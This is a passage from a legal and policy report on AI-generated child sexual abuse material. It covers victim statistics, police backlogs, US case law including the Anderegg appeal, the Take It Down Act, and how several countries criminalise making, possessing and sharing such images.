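NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified children who were direct victims of AI-generated CSAM. Its page on generative AI dates these cases to 2024 and 2025, while its annual report counts them from 2023. In many of the cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. This is a strong argument against giving a report lower priority merely because the image is fake, since the person who made it may live with the child. The number is far smaller than UNICEF's estimate of 1.2 million children, but it includes only victims whom someone reported and investigators then identified.

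Investigators also need to check whether a child in a seized picture is already known. Police send the files they find on suspects' devices to NCMEC's Child Victim Identification Program, which checks this for them. Until early 2026, they had to copy the files to a drive and post it, and many forces didn't bother. An electronic system opened on 29 January and had received more than 820 submissions when Shehan testified in early March. Police have identified more than 36,000 children in abuse images with the program's help. If a generated image shows a known victim, the program could save police from searching for a child who has already been found.

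### The queue police already had

The best recent evidence on police workload comes from England and Wales, where His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services found that demand had outgrown staffing (*The policing response to the investigation of online child sexual abuse*, 2026). The National Crime Agency, which receives most reports from companies and sorts them for local forces, received 25,645 referrals in 2019 and 72,161 in 2023. It passed 12,469 to forces in 2023 and 20,704 in 2024, a rise of 66%.

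Some forces could not keep up. One had 81 referrals waiting for officers to act, some more than a year old, and had not checked whether the suspects had since become more dangerous. In another, inspectors audited ten cases with devices waiting to be examined and found that the force had not updated its intelligence in any of them. Some forces took up to two years to examine a seized device, and a child in the suspect's home could remain unprotected throughout.

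Most of the growth in referrals came before image generators were in wide use, so AI did not cause this backlog. The 67,000 AI-linked reports that NCMEC received in 2024 were about 0.3% of that year's total. The inspectorate doesn't count AI cases separately, so nobody can say how much they add to the workload. They add to it most clearly when officers grade the images on a device. UK police use a national database that recognises images officers have already graded and relies on several gradings of each new image to check the result. A drive full of images already in the database might need almost no grading, but if a drive held 20,000 generated images that were new to it, one round of grading at ten seconds an image would take about 55 hours.

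Police forces use risk assessment tools to decide which suspects to visit first. The Kent internet risk assessment tool considers a suspect's previous offences, access to children and other behaviour, but it applies only to adult men, so it does not cover schoolboys who make fake nudes of classmates. A newer national tool, available since November 2023, covers women and under-18s and suggests a response time for each level of risk. The inspectorate found that some forces were missing the suggested times for both tools.

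Good organisation makes a large difference. Warwickshire Police used a National Crime Agency case management tool to open referrals and their images within a day of receiving them, and had no backlog. Cheshire Constabulary, which tracked the stage of every case, had no overdue work when inspectors visited in 2024. The inspectorate has given police leaders and the College of Policing until 31 December 2026 to produce a common method for deciding which seized devices to examine first.

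## What United States law can punish

A prosecutor in the United States needs a charge that fits the facts and that the Constitution allows. The First Amendment protects pictures as a form of speech, and the Supreme Court lets governments ban only a few kinds of speech, including obscenity and sexual imagery made with real children. A generated image that shows no real child may be obscene, but it does not belong to the second category, which causes most of the legal difficulty.

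### Four Supreme Court rulings

Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest, it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Juries apply the test case by case, so the outcome is uncertain in advance, though few would hesitate to find a realistic image of a small child being abused obscene.

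Governments may punish people who sell or send obscene material, but *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects people who merely keep it at home. The Supreme Court reversed Stanley's conviction for possessing three reels of obscene film that police had found in his house, and it rejected Georgia's argument that the state was protecting his mind from the films. Later rulings held that the right doesn't cover selling obscene material, importing it or carrying it across state lines. The Court in *Stanley* also left open the possibility that "compelling reasons" could override the right for some materials.

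The Court treated sexual images of real children differently in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), where a man had sold two films of boys to an undercover officer. It held that a state may ban such images even if they are not obscene, because they are a permanent record of the abuse, each new copy adds to the child's injury, and sales give people a reason to make more. The Court extended this rule to possession in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), after police found four photographs in a man's home. It held that *Stanley* did not protect him, because Ohio aimed to protect the children in the pictures and shrink the market for such images, not to control his thoughts.

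In 1996 Congress widened the ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor, including computer-generated ones. The Court struck that provision down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The law did not require an image to be obscene, so the government had to rely on *Ferber*, which was based on the harm to children in production. Images made without children caused no such harm. The Court also rejected the government's arguments that these images endanger children indirectly. It did not rule on altered photographs of real children, which the plaintiffs had not challenged.

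### What Congress did next

The ruling came on 16 April 2002, and the House passed a replacement bill ten weeks later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography*. That bill failed, but the PROTECT Act became law in April 2003. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2003) said the act was meant to restore the government's ability to prosecute these offences.

The Act first rewrote the definition of child pornography. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, a computer-generated image now counts if it is "indistinguishable" from one of a real minor, meaning an ordinary viewer would conclude the child was real. Drawings and cartoons do not count. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that nobody used an actual minor to produce the image, but must give notice of this defence at least 14 days before trial.

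Congress also created section 1466A, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*. It covers obscene depictions of any kind, including drawings, and the minor need not exist. Because it requires obscenity, it avoids the main fault that the Court had found in the 1996 law. A second part covers images of certain graphic acts that lack serious value, even if they don't meet the rest of the *Miller* test. A federal trial judge in Iowa held that part unconstitutional in 2008, so prosecutors have good reason to charge obscenity instead.

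Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, quote the committee's prediction that wholly synthetic images would remain prohibitively expensive to make for the foreseeable future, which held for about twenty years.

### United States v. Anderegg

In October 2023, Meta told the CyberTipline that an Instagram user had sent sexual images of children, apparently computer-generated, to a minor. Police traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer. The government alleges that he generated hundreds of such images with a model on his laptop, and concedes that none of them shows a real child or can be linked to one.

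Prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg with producing obscene images, distributing them, transferring them to a child under 16, and possessing them. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge under *Stanley* and kept the other three. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 a unanimous three-judge panel of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal. Judge Lee (2026) explains in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* that the panel first asked whether *Stanley* covered the case, then whether anything removed that protection.

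The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because section 1466A requires a link to interstate commerce, which it planned to prove by showing that the laptop had crossed state lines and that Anderegg had downloaded the model. The panel replied that this element only gives Congress the power to legislate, and that the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* concerned obscene material showing adults. The panel found that the ruling depended on the place, a private home, and not on what the films showed.

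Its other arguments concerned harm to real children, and each of them had already failed in 2002:

- Offenders may use the images to groom children. The Supreme Court had said that the government cannot ban speech because it might contribute to a crime at some indefinite time.
- Viewing them may make abuse seem normal. The Court had asked for a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" to abuse, and the panel noted that the government's new brief largely repeated its old one.
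- A ban would shrink the market for real abuse images. The Court had found this implausible, reasoning that few people would risk prosecution for abusing children if a computer could supply the same pictures.
- Nobody can tell generated images from photographs, so prosecutions fail and police search for children who do not exist. The Court had held that a government may not suppress lawful speech in order to reach unlawful speech.

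Finally, the government urged the panel not to follow *Free Speech Coalition* because the technology had changed so much. The judges admitted some misgivings about the precedent but said that only the Supreme Court could overrule it. They were right about their role, because people could not rely on precedent if lower courts ignored Supreme Court rulings on the same arguments.

Lee also wrote a separate concurrence, which Judge Kolar joined, so two of the three judges asked the Supreme Court for guidance. Lee noted that Justice Thomas foresaw this problem in 2002, when he thought that if technology ever defeated prosecutions over real children, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating a narrow category of otherwise lawful images. Lee also raised a point the government had not made, that the models may have been trained on real abuse images. The concurrence cites the New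 York Times article about AI-generated images "flooding the internet", whose figures came mostly from Amazon's mistaken reports. Lee cites the article only to show how realistic the images have become, so the error does not affect the reasoning, but it would weaken a Supreme Court brief that relied on those figures.

No request for rehearing or Supreme Court review is known. The ordinary 90-day deadline for petitioning the Supreme Court passed on 23 November 2026, though a justice can extend it by up to 60 days. The Court has less reason to take the case while no other appeals court directly disagrees. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit, which includes Arkansas and Missouri, upheld a section 1466A conviction over cartoons in the case Hall and Carpenter then took to the Supreme Court. But that charge required intent to distribute or a similar act, and nobody asked the judges whether a person may keep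 such images at home.

### What remains a crime

The ruling has limited practical effect. Anderegg still faces 5 to 20 years in prison on the production charge alone, for making images that he has a constitutional right to keep. Section 1466A still punishes production and receipt, which covers both people who generate an image at home and people who download one. In the three states where the ruling binds federal courts, prosecutors lose only the cases in which they can prove possession but not how the person got the image.

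That would change if a court extended *Stanley* to private production. The government's appeal concerned only possession, so the panel did not decide this question, and Anderegg could raise it after a conviction. The argument has some force, because it is hard to explain why someone may keep an obscene drawing at home but not make one there. The best reply is that the Supreme Court has confined *Stanley* to possession for more than fifty years and has never recognised a right to obtain the material.

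The table shows what federal law covers. The prison terms, from the U.S. Code, are for a first offence.

| Kind of image | Making it | Sending or receiving it | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph or video of real abuse | Crime | Crime, 5 to 20 years | Crime, up to 10 years, or 20 if the child is under 12 |
| Altered or generated image of an identifiable child | Crime if the maker means to distribute it (up to 15 years) or if it is obscene (5 to 20) | Crime, 5 to 20 years | Crime, up to 10 or 20 years |
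| Realistic image of no real child, obscene | Crime, 5 to 20 years | Crime, 5 to 20 years | Crime, up to 10 or 20 years, but protected in the Seventh Circuit |
| Realistic image of no real child, not obscene | No clear offence | Crime unless the defendant proves that no real child was used | Crime unless the defendant proves the same |
| Obscene drawing or cartoon | Crime, 5 to 20 years | Crime, 5 to 20 years | Crime, up to 10 or 20 years, but probably protected in the Seventh Circuit |

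A separate provision makes it a crime to send a minor an image that is, or appears to be, of a child in sexual conduct in order to persuade the minor to do something illegal. The sentence is 5 to 20 years in prison, and defendants cannot use the defence that no real child was used. This weakens the government's argument about grooming, since Congress has already criminalized that use of the images.

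### Does the reasoning still hold?

In 2003 Congress dealt with much of the risk that a collector will pass off photographs of real abuse as generated. Under the "indistinguishable" definition, prosecutors need to show only that the image looks real, and the defendant has to prove that it is not real. A collector who downloaded files from strangers will seldom be able to prove this, whereas someone who generated the images can point to saved instructions and the model itself. That person can still face an obscenity charge for making them. The government's fear that collectors of real abuse images will go free therefore seems overstated, at least for now.

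The concern has some basis, though. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the 2003 defence, and in 2002 it was sceptical of an earlier version that also put the burden of proof on the defendant. Other charges still require proof of a real child. Juries have often inferred this from the picture alone, but that inference gets weaker every year. Justice Thomas's exception would fit this situation, but the government would need to show that prosecutions are actually collapsing.

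The Court's assumption that cheap substitutes would drive images of real abuse out of the market has held up poorly. Cheap substitutes now exist, yet generated images were only about 1% of IWF's count for 2025. That share is a crude test, because many of the other images are old copies. The 2003 Senate report gives a better reason for doubt, describing the images as a by-product of abuse and not its main purpose. Substitutes would do little to stop a man who abuses his daughter and films it, because he is not responding to a shortage of images. But this also weakens the government's case, because a ban on synthetic images would not do much to stop him either.

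Training on real victims could change the legal position more. Lee's concurrence suggests that demand for generated images could create demand for real ones to train on, which would bring the case closer to *Osborne*. This seems far-fetched for a general-purpose model. The abuse images in the LAION-5B training set were collected automatically, and nobody abused a child to supply them. The argument is much stronger for an add-on file that an offender trained on recordings of particular victims, since people who trade such files have a reason to seek more recordings. The 2003 defence also requires that no actual minor was used to produce the image, and a prosecutor could argue that an image fails that condition if the model was trained on photographs of real children. Courts might well reject this, because it would make the defence unavailable for almost every modern generator. In any case,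 the government would have to prove what the model was trained on, and the record in *Anderegg* contained no such evidence.

The law is clearest when the picture shows an identifiable child. The federal definition covers images altered or created to make a recognisable minor appear to engage in sexual conduct, and prosecutors do not have to prove the child's name. It also covers images made from pictures of someone who was a minor at the time but is now an adult, which protects survivors like Olivia. The defence that no real child was used does not apply. In *Free Speech Coalition*, the Supreme Court said that such images "implicate the interests of real children", but it did not decide whether the ban on them was constitutional.

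Lower courts have mostly agreed. In 2020 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, upheld the conviction of a man who possessed pictures with his grandchildren's faces on adult bodies. But in 2008 New Hampshire's highest court held that the state could not punish a man for merely possessing similar composites, because no child had taken part in the acts shown. The Fifth Circuit has the better argument, because a child whose classmates or relatives can recognise her in such a picture is injured no matter whose body it shows.

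Critics of the precedent focus on images that show no real person. Lyons (2026) argues in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that the 2002 Court could not have imagined AI-generated abuse images at this scale, and that its reasons at least deserve another look. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law. Both are right that what seemed speculative in 2002 is now ordinary.

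Defenders of the precedent can reply that scale doesn't establish a link between synthetic images and abuse. *Free Speech Coalition* left room for the government to show a closer connection, but researchers have not found one. The panel looked at some of the research and called the results inconclusive. *Stanley* rejected a general worry about what private viewing does to a person's mind, so little of that decision would remain if the same worry were enough to justify a ban. Since making, sending and receiving obscene images all remain crimes, a ban on possession would add fairly little. The case for overturning the precedent would be stronger if the government brought evidence of failed prosecutions, or of abuse committed to supply images for a model.

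### State laws

Most child abuse cases in the United States go through state courts, so state law often matters more than section 1466A. In August 2025, Enough Abuse, a campaign group whose list the concurrence cites, counted 45 states with laws against AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM. Some of these laws cover only identifiable children, some require obscenity, and some are worded broadly enough to cover any realistic image.

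State laws against images of identifiable children are the easiest to defend. A law that requires obscenity can safely punish making or distributing images, but it is vulnerable if it punishes possession at home. A law that bans realistic images of imaginary children without requiring obscenity conflicts with *Free Speech Coalition*, and a state legislature cannot change that by mentioning AI.

In 2025, Texas made it a crime to possess obscene material that appears to show a child, whether a photograph, a cartoon or AI output. *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026), from the Dallas radio station WBAP, says *Anderegg* creates a potential constitutional test for that law. Texas courts do not have to follow the Seventh Circuit, but they must follow *Stanley*, and a defendant there can make the same argument.

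*A court's ruling on AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (Hayes, 2026) describes similar concern from an advocate in Missouri. The Eighth Circuit, which covers Missouri, upheld the federal possession offence in 2019 against a claim that it was invalid in every case. A defendant can still argue that it is invalid in a particular case, which is how Anderegg won. Investigators can reduce the risk by looking for proof of how the images arrived on a device, such as messages, download records and a model's saved output, instead of relying on their presence alone.

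### The Take It Down Act

Many fakes that circulate in schools are simple nudes. Federal child pornography law may not cover them, because it requires sexually explicit conduct, and nudity alone meets that definition only if the picture is a "lascivious exhibition". The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, fills much of this gap. The Act is separate from NCMEC's hash-based removal service of the same name.

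The Act makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery", meaning a realistic fake made with AI or other software. For an image of a minor, prosecutors must prove that the publisher meant to humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify sexual desire. The maximum sentence is three years for an image of a minor and two for an image of an adult. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime, with a maximum of 30 months if it shows a minor and 18 months if it shows an adult, which helps against blackmail. These rules have applied since the Act was signed. They do not cover making a fake without showing it to anyone, or images of people who do not exist.

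Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required websites and apps that host users' content to accept removal requests. A person in the image, or someone acting for them, must identify it, state in good faith that its publication was not consensual, and sign the request. The company then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty and can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. Email providers are exempt. The Act does not expressly exempt encrypted messaging, and civil liberties groups have warned that this omission could push companies to weaken encryption.

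The Act is a considerable improvement for children over a voluntary system because it applies to covered sites whether or not their owners care about the problem. But a victim can make a request only after publication, so NCMEC's service is still the better choice before a blackmailer has posted anything. The duty to look for identical copies also arguably doesn't cover cropped or resized pictures, though the Act doesn't stop companies from using perceptual hashes to catch them.

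The removal rule may also lead companies to take down lawful images. A company faces penalties for leaving up an image it should have removed, but none for removing a lawful one in good faith, and the Act gives the person who posted it no right to contest the decision. With two days to decide, a small site will probably remove almost anything someone complains about. That is tolerable for a fake nude of a schoolgirl, which has no value to anyone else. It is harder to accept for news photographs or lawful adult material, and a court challenge is more likely to arise over those than over an image of a child.

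## How other countries draw the line

Few courts protect expression as strongly as the US Supreme Court does, so legislators elsewhere have had more freedom to ban sexual images of children who do not exist. Their laws differ widely on whether an image must show a real child, whether it must look like a photograph, and which acts are crimes. Making, possessing, viewing and sharing are often separate offences with separate exceptions.

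In a hypothetical case, an adult uses an open-weight model on a home computer to generate one realistic abuse image of a young child who does not exist and resembles nobody in particular. The adult keeps the file on that computer and never shows it to anyone. In the three US states that the Seventh Circuit covers, this person may keep the image but can go to prison for making it.

| Jurisdiction | Must a real child be involved? | Must the image look like a photograph? | Acts that are crimes | The image made and kept at home |
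|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | No | No, but other images fall under a lesser offence | Making, possessing, sharing; viewing online usually counts as making | Crime |
| EU (2011 directive) | No | It must be "realistic" if no real person appears in it | Making, possessing, knowingly accessing, sharing | Each state may exempt it |
| Germany (children under 14) | No | It must be realistic for possession to be a crime | Possessing, accessing, sharing; making an invented image only if it is meant for others | Crime to possess |
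| Canada | No | No | Making, possessing, accessing, sharing | Probably lawful |
| Australia | No | No | Making, possessing, accessing, sharing | Crime under state law |
| Japan | Yes | No | Making, possessing for sexual interest, sharing | Lawful |
| South Korea | No | No, but the figure must clearly appear to be a child | Making, possessing, viewing, sharing | Crime, with a five-year minimum that judges can reduce |
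| India | Probably not | It must look like a real child under the main definition | Making, browsing, downloading, sharing; possessing in some circumstances | Probably a crime to make |

### The UK's test of appearance

Parliament extended English law to computer-made images in 1994, when the worry was photo-editing software, by adding "pseudo-photographs" to the Protection of Children Act 1978. A pseudo-photograph is an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. If the main impression is that the person shown is a child, the court must treat that person as a child, even if some physical features are an adult's. Prosecutors don't have to find a real child or explain how the defendant produced the image.

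In England, making such an image carries up to 10 years in prison, and possessing one carries up to five. Judges have read "making" very broadly. In *R v Bowden*, the Court of Appeal held that downloading an image from the internet makes a new copy of it, and later rulings applied the same reasoning to opening an image on a screen. England therefore punishes most online viewing without a separate offence for it. The person in the hypothetical case made an image in the ordinary sense of the word, so the making charge is simple.

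An image that doesn't look like a photograph fails the test. In *Goodland v DPP* (2000), the judges quashed the conviction of a defendant whose image consisted of parts of two photographs taped together, because nobody would take it for a single photograph. They thought a photocopy of it might have qualified. Cartoons also fail the test, but in 2009 Parliament made it a crime to possess a non-photographic "prohibited image" of a child, with a maximum sentence of three years. The image must be pornographic and grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and it must either show one of a list of sexual acts or focus on the child's genitals or anal region.

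According to the IWF, these offences together cover AI-generated abuse images whether or not they are realistic. The lesser offence now applies to few such images. In 2025, IWF analysts assessed 81 AI-generated images as prohibited images, fewer than 2% of the illegal AI-generated images they found.

A test based on appearance works well for generated images. As generators improve, it gets harder for American prosecutors to prove that a child is real, but easier for British prosecutors to prove that an image looks like a photograph, which the jury can decide by looking at the image.

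In the best-known British case, a Bolton court jailed Hugh Nelson for 18 years in October 2024 after he used software to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images, some for paying customers who knew the child. His crimes also included encouraging other men to rape children, so the sentence is a poor guide to what a court would give someone for a single image of an invented child.

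### The EU's minimum rules

EU directives on criminal law set a minimum that each member state must write into its own law. *Directive 2011/93/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) requires states to criminalise, among other material, "realistic images" of a child in sexually explicit conduct, even if the child does not exist. The maximum sentence must be at least one year for possessing or knowingly accessing such material, two years for distributing it and three years for producing it.

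Article 5(8) then allows an exception that fits the hypothetical case almost exactly. A state may choose not to punish the production and possession of realistic images if several conditions hold:

- The producer made and keeps them solely for private use.
- The producer did not use pornographic material showing a real child, or a real person who appears to be one, to make them.
- There is no risk that the material will spread.

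The condition about source material matters more for AI than its drafters could have known. An offender who trained an add-on file on recordings of a victim would plainly fail it. It is less clear whether a person would fail it by using a general-purpose model trained on LAION-5B, the image collection in which researchers found links to abuse images. The condition concerns material used "for the purpose of" producing the image, which suggests a deliberate choice by the producer, and most users don't know what a model was trained on. Such a defendant would have a good argument that the exception still applied.

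In German law, the line depends on both the offence and the child's age. For children under 14, possessing or accessing an image of a real or realistic event is a crime, with a sentence of three months to five years. The offence of making an image without intending to pass it on covers only real events. A German court would therefore convict the person in the hypothetical case of possessing the image but not of making it, the reverse of the position in the Seventh Circuit. For children aged 14 to 17, the possession offence also covers only real events, so a German adult may keep a realistic generated image of an invented 16-year-old.

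Gaps like this help explain the IWF's statement that AI-generated abuse imagery is not illegal in every member state, although the directive has covered realistic images since 2011. Altered photographs of real teenagers raise a different difficulty because two sets of EU rules apply to them. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires states to criminalise sharing manipulated intimate images without consent, whereas a child's consent generally makes no difference to whether an abuse image is illegal. *Overlapping offences, divergent logics* (Rigotti, Pasvanti Gkioka and colleagues, 2025) examines how the 2024 directive fits with the older law on child abuse images.

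### The replacement directive

The EU is close to replacing its 2011 rules. The European Commission's 2024 proposal added "reproductions or representations" to "realistic images" so that the definition would cover deepfakes and later technology. The Council of the European Union's *The draft Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which sets out the member governments' negotiating position, kept that wording. It also kept the private-use exception but dropped the condition that there be no risk of the material spreading, which would have widened the exception just as realistic images became trivial to copy.

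Parliament adopted its own position by 599 votes to 2, with 62 abstentions (European Parliament, *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children*, 2025). Negotiators for the two sides reached agreement on 22 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Combating child sexual abuse*, 2026). ECLAG (2026), a coalition of child-protection groups, welcomed the deal the same day but said technical work on the text would take some months. In November, the EPP Group said in *Justice for child sexual abuse victims must not expire* that Parliament's civil liberties committee was about to endorse it. The full Parliament and the governments vote after the committee, and each state then needs time to change its law.

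Jeroen Lenaers, the Dutch member who led Parliament's negotiations, says possessing AI-generated material has been a legal grey area in some states. Lenaers (2026) writes in *A turning point for protecting Europe's children online* that such material will now be illegal throughout the EU. Read literally, that would end the private-use exception, but his summary may leave out an optional exception that the governments wanted to keep. Whether a state can still excuse the person in the hypothetical case depends on the adopted wording. The new directive also makes it a crime to design or distribute AI systems intended to produce abuse material.

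### Canada's exception for private creation

Canada's Criminal Code covers any visual representation of a person who is, or "is depicted as being", under 18 and engaged in explicit sexual activity. The definition applies however the image was made and whether or not it looks like a photograph. The maximum prison sentence is 14 years for making such material and 10 for possessing or accessing it.

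The Supreme Court of Canada interpreted these words in *R v Sharpe* (2001). Robin Sharpe, charged over photographs and written stories, argued that the ban on possession violated his freedom of expression. The Court held that "person" includes imaginary people, which brings drawings and wholly synthetic images within the law. It upheld the ban but read in two exceptions. The first protects recordings of lawful sexual activity that the participants keep to themselves. The second protects written or visual material that the accused created alone, holds alone and keeps strictly for personal use. This second exception covers both making and possessing the material, but ends once the material is shared.

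*5 Eyes Report Canada*, by Childlight, a child-safety research institute at the University of Edinburgh, finds that the Code does not specifically ban AI-generated abuse material. It lists this personal-use exception and another for art as the remaining gaps. The art defence fails, however, if the work poses an undue risk of harm to children.

On its face, the exception for private creation covers the person in the hypothetical case. The weak point is the word "alone". The judges were thinking of diaries and drawings, but a user who types a request relies on software that other people trained on other people's photographs. A prosecutor could call this joint work. The defence could answer that using a company's pencil or editing program does not make a drawing or manipulated image joint work. The prosecution's better argument is that the Court protected this material because it posed little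 danger to children while it stayed private, whereas a realistic file can reach thousands of people after one careless or malicious click. The image is probably lawful in Canada, but this will remain uncertain until an appeal court rules on the point.

The exception does not protect people who start from recordings of real children. In 2023, a Quebec judge sentenced Steven Larouche to more than three years in prison for making deepfake abuse videos by putting children's faces on the bodies of other children in existing recordings. He received a further term for possessing a very large collection of abuse files.

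### Australia's test of offensiveness

Australian federal law bans "child abuse material", which includes any representation of a person who is, or appears to be, under 18 and in a sexual pose or activity, if reasonable people would find it offensive in all the circumstances. Cartoons can qualify. In judging offensiveness, the court considers ordinary standards of decency and any artistic, literary or educational merit. The maximum sentence for the main online offences is 15 years.

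In *McEwen v Simmons* (2008), a New South Wales judge had to decide how far such wording goes. A man had pornographic drawings of the children from *The Simpsons* on his computer. Justice Adams held that a cartoon character can be a "person", even with yellow skin and four fingers on each hand, because the law covers fictional people as well as real ones. He accepted that the law's main purpose was to prevent the abuse of real children, but thought Parliament also meant to deter material that could feed demand for images of real abuse.

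Australia's federal offences depend on use of the internet or a phone network, because the constitution gives the federal parliament power over communications but not over crime in general. A person who generated an image offline and never sent it anywhere might not be committing a federal offence. State laws cover such cases. In New South Wales, for example, producing or possessing child abuse material carries up to 10 years in prison, regardless of how the person made or obtained it. Childlight's *Legal challenges in tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2025), which compares Australia with the UK, the US, Canada and New Zealand, treats accountability as the main question in all five.

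Australian courts have sentenced people over generated images. In March 2024, a Tasmanian man received two years in prison for offences that included possessing AI-generated abuse material. In July, a court in Victoria sentenced another man to 13 months for online offences that included using an AI program to produce such material. Both sentences are much shorter than the maximum, and they are a better guide than Nelson's to what an offender who contacted no child could expect.

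### South Korea's two laws

South Korea would punish the hypothetical case most harshly. Its law on sexual offences against children and young people covers images of any person "or representation" that viewers would clearly perceive as a child. Producing such material carries five years to life in prison, and knowingly possessing or viewing it carries at least one year.

A case from Busan is close to the hypothetical one. In 2023, the district court sentenced a man in his forties to two and a half years for generating about 360 images with a text-to-image program, although he had not distributed them. The judges rejected the argument that generated images fall outside the law, reasoning that the pictures were realistic enough to look like real children. The sentence was half the statutory minimum, normally the lowest Korean judges can go for mitigating circumstances.

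South Korea tightened a separate law, on sexual deepfakes of real people of any age, after a wave of cases in 2024. Groups on Telegram had made and shared thousands of fakes of pupils, students and soldiers. According to IWF, the cases involved more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions, 92% of the victims were teenagers or in their twenties, and more than 80% of the people arrested were teenagers. The National Assembly made possessing or viewing such fakes a crime punishable by up to three years in prison, and raised the maximum sentence for making and sharing them to seven years. It also removed the requirement to prove that the maker intended to distribute the fake.

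Punishing viewers makes sense for group chats where dozens of people look at a fake of a classmate and only one made it. But it also means the new offences will often apply to teenagers, and most of the makers were teenagers too. The deepfake law doesn't apply to the hypothetical image, because the image doesn't use a real person's face, body or voice. The older law on child abuse material does apply, and its penalties are far heavier.

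### Japan's requirement of a real child

Japan's 1999 law on child prostitution and child pornography protects the rights of individual children and defines a child as anyone under 18. Courts have taken this to mean that the law covers only images of a child who exists or existed. Possession for one's own sexual interest became a crime only in 2014, punishable by up to one year in prison, and police began enforcing the ban in July 2015.

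Computer graphics can qualify as child pornography in Japan. In January 2020, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had made computer-generated nude images based on photographs of real girls published decades earlier, holding that the girls did not need to be under 18 when he made the images. He had sold sets of such images, but the lower courts found that only three of 34 were child pornography, because the others could not be tied closely enough to a real child. He was fined 300,000 yen.

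The hypothetical image is therefore lawful in Japan, though selling or publishing it could break the obscenity law. That law also covers images of adults, but it doesn't punish private possession. The law is less clear on altered photographs. If an app puts a real schoolgirl's face on an invented naked body, prosecutors have had reason to doubt that the 1999 law applies, because the body isn't hers.

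That doubt has led to the most concrete reform so far. In 2025, Tottori Prefecture amended its ordinance on protecting young people to ban AI-generated sexual images made from photographs of real children, and later added an administrative fine of up to 50,000 yen (a few hundred dollars). The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child had urged Japan in 2019 to go further and criminalise sexual images of figures depicted as children, including making, possessing and viewing them. Tottori's ordinance, like national law, still requires a real child, and no national amendment to drop that requirement is known.

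Japan's reluctance comes partly from an earlier dispute. In 2013, the governing parties proposed a possession offence together with a clause requiring the government to study whether comics, animation and computer graphics lead to crimes against children. Manga artists and publishers saw the study as a first step towards censorship. Legislators dropped the clause before passing the law in 2014, so the ban on possession covers images of real children but not drawings.

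### India's overlapping offences

India's law on making child sexual abuse images is unusually broad. Section 67B of its Information Technology Act, added in 2008, punishes anyone who "creates text or digital images" depicting children in an obscene, indecent or sexually explicit way. It also covers people who browse for, download or share such material. The maximum sentence for a first offence is five years in prison. The section doesn't specify whether the child must be real, but a 2019 amendment to India's main law against child sexual abuse defines child pornography to include a computer-generated image "indistinguishable from an actual child". Courts will probably read the two laws together.

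Possession is more complicated. The main child-protection law punishes people who keep such material intending to share it and fail to delete or report it, with higher penalties for distributing it or storing it for profit. In 2024, the Madras High Court quashed a case against a man who had two abuse videos on his phone, ruling that downloading and watching them privately was not a crime. The Supreme Court restored the case that September, holding that a court may infer an intention to share from a failure to delete or report, and that section 67B is broad enough to cover viewing. In the hypothetical case, a prosecutor would do better to charge the defendant with making the image under section 67B than with possessing it.

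### What a worldwide count would hide

Early in 2026, UNICEF called on all countries to criminalise creating AI-generated abuse material, according to *UNICEF calls for criminalization of AI content depicting child sex abuse*, which shows that it considered many national laws inadequate. A simple count of countries that cover such material would be misleading, though. Canada's law has included imaginary children for decades, yet it probably allows the hypothetical image. Japan's law excludes imaginary children but can cover a computer graphic based on a real child. Germany's law covers generated images of children under 14 but has a gap for older teenagers. A useful count would record separately whether a country punishes making, possessing and sharing, and whether it does so for altered photographs or only for photographs of actual abuse. No current count does this reliably for AI-generated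 material.

### The arguments for and against

The Canadian and American supreme courts considered similar evidence but reached different results, mainly because they required different amounts of proof. In *Sharpe*, the Canadian judges said that Parliament needed only a "reasoned apprehension of harm". They accepted that abuse images may make abuse seem normal to some viewers, fuel some people's fantasies and help offenders groom children, though they acknowledged that the scientific evidence for some of these effects was weak or mixed. A year later, the US Supreme Court demanded a direct link to abuse and found none. Someone who thinks a legislature may act on a reasonable fear will accept most of the bans described here, but few of them would meet a requirement to prove the danger first.

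South Korea's Constitutional Court upheld the country's ban on sexual representations of children by five votes to four in 2015. The majority accepted that repeated exposure could distort how viewers see children and encourage offences against them. The dissenting judges thought the link between virtual images and real crimes was unproven and the penalties too harsh for material with no victim.

Legislators have often stated the case with more confidence than the research supports. The governments' draft for the new EU directive says "research has shown" that viewing abuse material, whether real or merely realistic, is often a first step towards hands-on abuse. The surveys of people who use abuse material are too weak to establish that, and none isolates generated images. Britain's Home Office was more candid in its 2007 consultation paper on what became the 2009 offence, saying it knew of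 no specific research linking fantasy images to offences against children. It wanted the law partly because police kept finding fantasy images in collections that also held photographs of real abuse, and had no power to seize the fantasy images.

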